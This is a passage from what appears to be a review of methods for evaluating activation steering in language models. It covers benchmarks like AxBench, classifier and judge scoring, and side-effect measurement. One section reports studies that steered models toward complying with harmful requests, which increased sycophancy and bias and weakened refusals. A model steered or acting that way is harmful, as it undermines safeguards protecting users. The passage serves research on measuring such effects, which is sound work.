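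Truthfulness showed the opposite pattern in one of Li and colleagues' tests, where steering greatly improved written answers but hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy. A study could therefore report success or failure on both corrigibility and truthfulness, depending on which it tested with multiple choice and which with written answers.

Probabilities can also reveal an effect that a single written answer misses. Pres and colleagues steered the model toward short-sightedness, asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year, and supplied the start of a farsighted answer. The model continued with "latter" and chose to wait, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%. Together, the short-sighted words "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had about 55%, while none of the unsteered model's ten most likely words was short-sighted. With random sampling, the steered model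 would often have given the opposite answer.

Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They then measured how steering changed each continuation's rescaled log-likelihood, concentrating on the cases where the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour. In the hardest quarter, Li and colleagues' truthfulness method raised the score of the true continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of the false ones by the same amount. The short-sightedness vector lowered the score of the desired continuations by 0.02 and that of the others by 0.05. This would count as a success under a measure that only compares the two, even though the desired text became less likely.

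This test is also limited because the steered model never writes the continuations. Steering may raise the probability the model assigns to GPT-4's honest answer without making the model write that answer.

### Classifiers and steered summaries

The simplest automatic measure for free text is a word count. Turner and colleagues counted nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon" for their wedding vector, but no such list exists for honesty. Trained classifiers cover more concepts. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used them to score steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. The study tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. The table shows averages for news summaries by the smallest Llama model.

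| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Simple language (US school grade, lower is simpler) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

By these figures, steering at strength 2 controls sentiment far better than a prompt. But the classifiers don't check whether the summary is true, so they count a false summary as a success if it has the target sentiment. For example, one article covered criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace, but the summary at strength 1.5 stated that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

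Quality falls steeply when steering is strong. GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries at each of several strengths of steering for readability, scoring faithfulness to the source and fluency from 0 to 1. Without steering, faithfulness averaged 0.93 and fluency 0.98. At strength 1 they were 0.92 and 0.93, but at strength 2 they fell to 0.69 and 0.45. Larger models lost less quality under strong steering. Prompting hardly affected quality in any of the models, and it controlled the larger ones about as well as steering did.

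Classifiers also become unreliable once the text starts to break down. When steering strength increased from 1 to 2, one readability classifier rated the text as even simpler, while GPT-5 mini's simplicity rating fell from 0.92 to 0.84. Two toxicity classifiers gave the same strength-2 summaries average scores of 0.27 and 0.04. Their scales differ, but a researcher using only the second would have seen almost no effect.

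Toxicity was the hardest of the four properties to elicit. Steering alone had little effect until the summaries degenerated into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this weak effect to safety training. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, Llama 3B wrote toxic summaries at moderate steering strengths, so whether steering can elicit toxicity depends partly on the prompt. They could not measure whether steering suppresses toxicity, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none.

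### Perplexity and repetition

Researchers have used perplexity as evidence of both success and damage. Turner and colleagues took lower perplexity on wedding texts as a sign that their vector worked. The 2024 comparison of six concepts uses PNES, which counts higher perplexity on ordinary replies as a loss of fluency. The summarisation study measured the perplexity of the steered text.

When used to measure fluency, perplexity can miss repetition, one of the most common failures, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and their perplexity can be low. Braun and colleagues therefore also divided the number of distinct word pairs by the total number. "So bad so bad so bad" has five word pairs but only two distinct ones, "so bad" and "bad so", so its ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. In their experiments, this ratio was the most sensitive of the automatic fluency measures at moderate steering strengths.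 Neither measure detects invented content in a fluent summary, such as made-up praise for an airline.

### Combining several scores

A model judge can score the concept, relevance and fluency separately, but choosing the best setting usually requires a single number. For example, a combined score is needed to rank an answer that scores 100 for the concept and 20 for coherence against one that scores 50 and 60.

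| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 55 | A |
| Harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$ | 33 | 55 | B |
| Product divided by 100 | 20 | 30 | B |

The arithmetic mean lets a strong concept score compensate for nearly unreadable text. A coherent answer with no trace of the concept gets 50 points under the arithmetic mean but zero under the other two rules. Robertson and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for their search and the product when they compared judges, so the two sets of results may favour different settings.

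The score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Suppose every answer scores 100 for coherence, but half score 100 for the concept and half score 0. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging gives 50. Averaging first gives 50 for the concept and 100 for coherence, and their harmonic mean is 67. The first method is better for measuring reliability because it requires the same answer to succeed on both.

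### AxBench

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses that stricter method. A judge gives each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three. The benchmark covers 500 concepts and tests two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. For every concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten general instructions, used five to choose among 14 steering strengths and scored the method on the other five.

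The table gives averages over the models and layers. Detection is the AUROC for telling texts with the concept from texts without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small add-on weights) | – | 0.615 |
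| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for detection and steering) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, so it can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, an average of 0.239 for difference-in-means steering means that at most 24% of its answers scored above zero. The rest were rated 0 on at least one of the three ratings. For prompting, between 45% and 89% of answers scored above zero.

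As in the 2024 comparison, methods that detected concepts well didn't always steer well. The probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means did but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

Two choices may have lowered difference-in-means' scores. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength but not the layer, and in the larger model the method scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. The examples were also poorly matched. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model itself wrote the texts without it, in reply to other instructions, so the vectors probably include some of the difference in style between the two models.

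AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues warn that these descriptions tend to concern single words or tokens and to miss more abstract ideas. A typical task is to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to an unrelated instruction. AxBench is therefore good evidence about adding a subject to an answer, but it doesn't test honesty under pressure, whether a joke is funny, or anything like appropriateness, where the right behaviour depends on the request. It scores only five answers per concept for each model and layer, so it is much better suited to comparing methods than to ranking individual concepts.

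### The rebuttal on sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underrated sparse autoencoders by choosing and labelling the features badly. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active in a large share of the tokens in baseball posts and in few other posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

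On the larger Gemma 2 model, features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (roughly 0.6), but prompting scored higher. The paper's full title says that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but the paper describes itself as a partial rebuttal, and the same approach didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that simpler labels are easier for the model to understand. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with its score on the original 500 concepts.

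The chosen features steered better than random ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen scored both groups against their original labels, so the choice of feature matters and easier labels can't explain the whole result. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. They present this as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for each concept.

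### Side effects on other behaviours

AxBench would not register a vector that adds the right concept and also makes the model more willing to help with crimes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for such changes in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and ran tests from 17 datasets before and after. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

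$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target category. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 10. It is also 10 if all four change by 10 points. Improvements count as much as losses, so $E$ measures how far a vector's effects spread rather than how much harm it does.

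The side effects were largest in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. Average entanglement in the most affected category exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other models. Some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a researcher who checks only an exam score will miss most of the side effects.

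The direction of a side effect often depended on the model:

- Steering toward compliance with harmful requests made models more sycophantic. It also severely increased explicit bias and weakened moral judgement in Llama, but had almost no effect on either in Qwen.
- Reducing contradictions of a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When Siu and colleagues restricted this steering to inputs that met a condition, Llama still became more biased and partly lost its refusals.
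- In Qwen, conditional steering that reduced implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

Dividing the effect on each target by the entanglement lets us compare the three targets under one method. The figures below are for a version of difference-in-means that removes the direction from the activations.

| Target | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compliance with harmful requests | – | 6.50 | 4.48 |
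| Fewer hallucinations | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Less bias | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |

A negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse. Hallucination is the least favourable target here. The high ratios for bias call for more caution, because a small effect can have a high ratio if the side effects are even smaller. Even where steering against bias worked, its effectiveness stayed below 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on the bias tests.

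The rule for choosing settings also affects the result. Siu and colleagues normally rejected vectors that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this check, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucinations and increasing harmful compliance, but entanglement rose sharply in most cases, often more than doubling.

The summarisation study found far fewer side effects. Toxicity steering made summaries more negative, but the other vectors hardly changed unrelated properties until the text broke down. However, the study only checked topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, so it would have missed any change in the models' sycophancy or political views.

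### Whether to trust model judges

Most of the newer results rely on a language model to score the outputs. Human ratings are the natural check, but they are slow to collect. Robertson and colleagues had three model judges score the same 88,000 answers. At 30 seconds per answer, one person would need more than 700 hours. The largest human studies described earlier, of emotional tone and creativity, covered far fewer settings.

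The three judges mostly agreed on which layers and strengths worked better. Across 800 combinations of concept and setting, the correlations between their average concept scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. But some judges gave higher scores than others, with overall averages of 59.2 for Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If 50 points counted as success, the average answer would pass with Gemma and fail with the other two. Gemma 3 12B, which gave the highest scores, belongs to the same model family as the steered model. That may be a coincidence, but a judge from another family would be a safer choice.

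The judges agreed less on the order of the concepts. For each concept, Robertson and colleagues took the best result according to each judge and compared the three rankings. GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite had a rank correlation of 0.93, but Gemma's ranking had correlations of only 0.72 and 0.68 with theirs. With 20 concepts, a correlation of 0.7 means that a concept's position typically differs by four or five places between two rankings. All three judges picked the same best setting for nine concepts, and each picked a different one for four. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge doesn't affect which concepts are most or least steerable. That may be true, but the order of the concepts in between is uncertain.

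Judges can also make the same mistake. Under this study's instructions for humour, an answer "should aim to entertain with levity and wit", so a bad pun can earn a high score from all three judges. Robertson and colleagues checked several hundred scores by hand and found them broadly reasonable, but they don't report agreement for humour separately.

Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched or nearly matched the intended concept but got 0 for it from the AxBench judge. With a feature for Spain, for example, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish. Another of their sample answers suggests that the judge can also score answers too high, although they don't present it as an error. With a dinosaur feature, the model was asked to name a video channel about applying to graduate school. It suggested names for a dinosaur channel, such as "Mesozoic Mayhem", and the judge gave it full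 marks for following the instruction. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge's scores were biased towards one method.

The earlier checks against human judgments leave doubt about how well judges score humour and creativity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' raters mostly agreed with the judge about humour, but only on pairs with very different scores, and the 2024 creativity judge was tested on existing replies rather than steered ones. A judge's humour score is therefore reasonable evidence that the tone became more playful, but weak evidence that the answers became funnier. A creativity score has the same limitation.

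The corrections for humour and creativity described earlier assume that a judge errs equally often in both directions. For a judge that doesn't, let $s$ be the share of answers with the concept that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of answers without it that the judge wrongly accepts. If these rates are the same for steered and unsteered text, a measured change of $\Delta p$ corresponds to a true change of

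$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta p}{s - f}$$

If a judge recognises 90% of the answers that express a concept ($s = 0.9$) and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't ($f = 0.1$), a measured rise of 30 percentage points means a true rise of 37.5. If the judge accepts 30% of unfunny answers as humorous and $s$ is still 0.9, the same measured rise for humour means a true rise of 50 points. Steering can therefore work considerably better for one concept than for another with the same score.

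### What a fair comparison would report

The main comparisons of concepts so far each leave out some of the information that a reader needs to check the ranking. At a minimum, a fair comparison would report:

- Results for every concept in the same format, with written answers if people will use the vector for writing. The unsteered model and a good prompt should answer the same questions.
- Separate scores for the concept, relevance and fluency at several strengths, before any formula combines them. Tasks with a source text also need a score for accuracy.
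- How many layers, strengths and vectors the researchers tried for each concept, and results on questions that played no part in the choice.
- The share of inputs on which steering had the opposite effect, and the margin of error for each concept's score.
- How often the judge agrees with people about steered answers, separately for each concept and including borderline cases. For humour, the raters should say whether an answer is funny as well as whether it tries to be.
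- Changes in a fixed set of other behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and factual accuracy, at the same strength that produced the main result.
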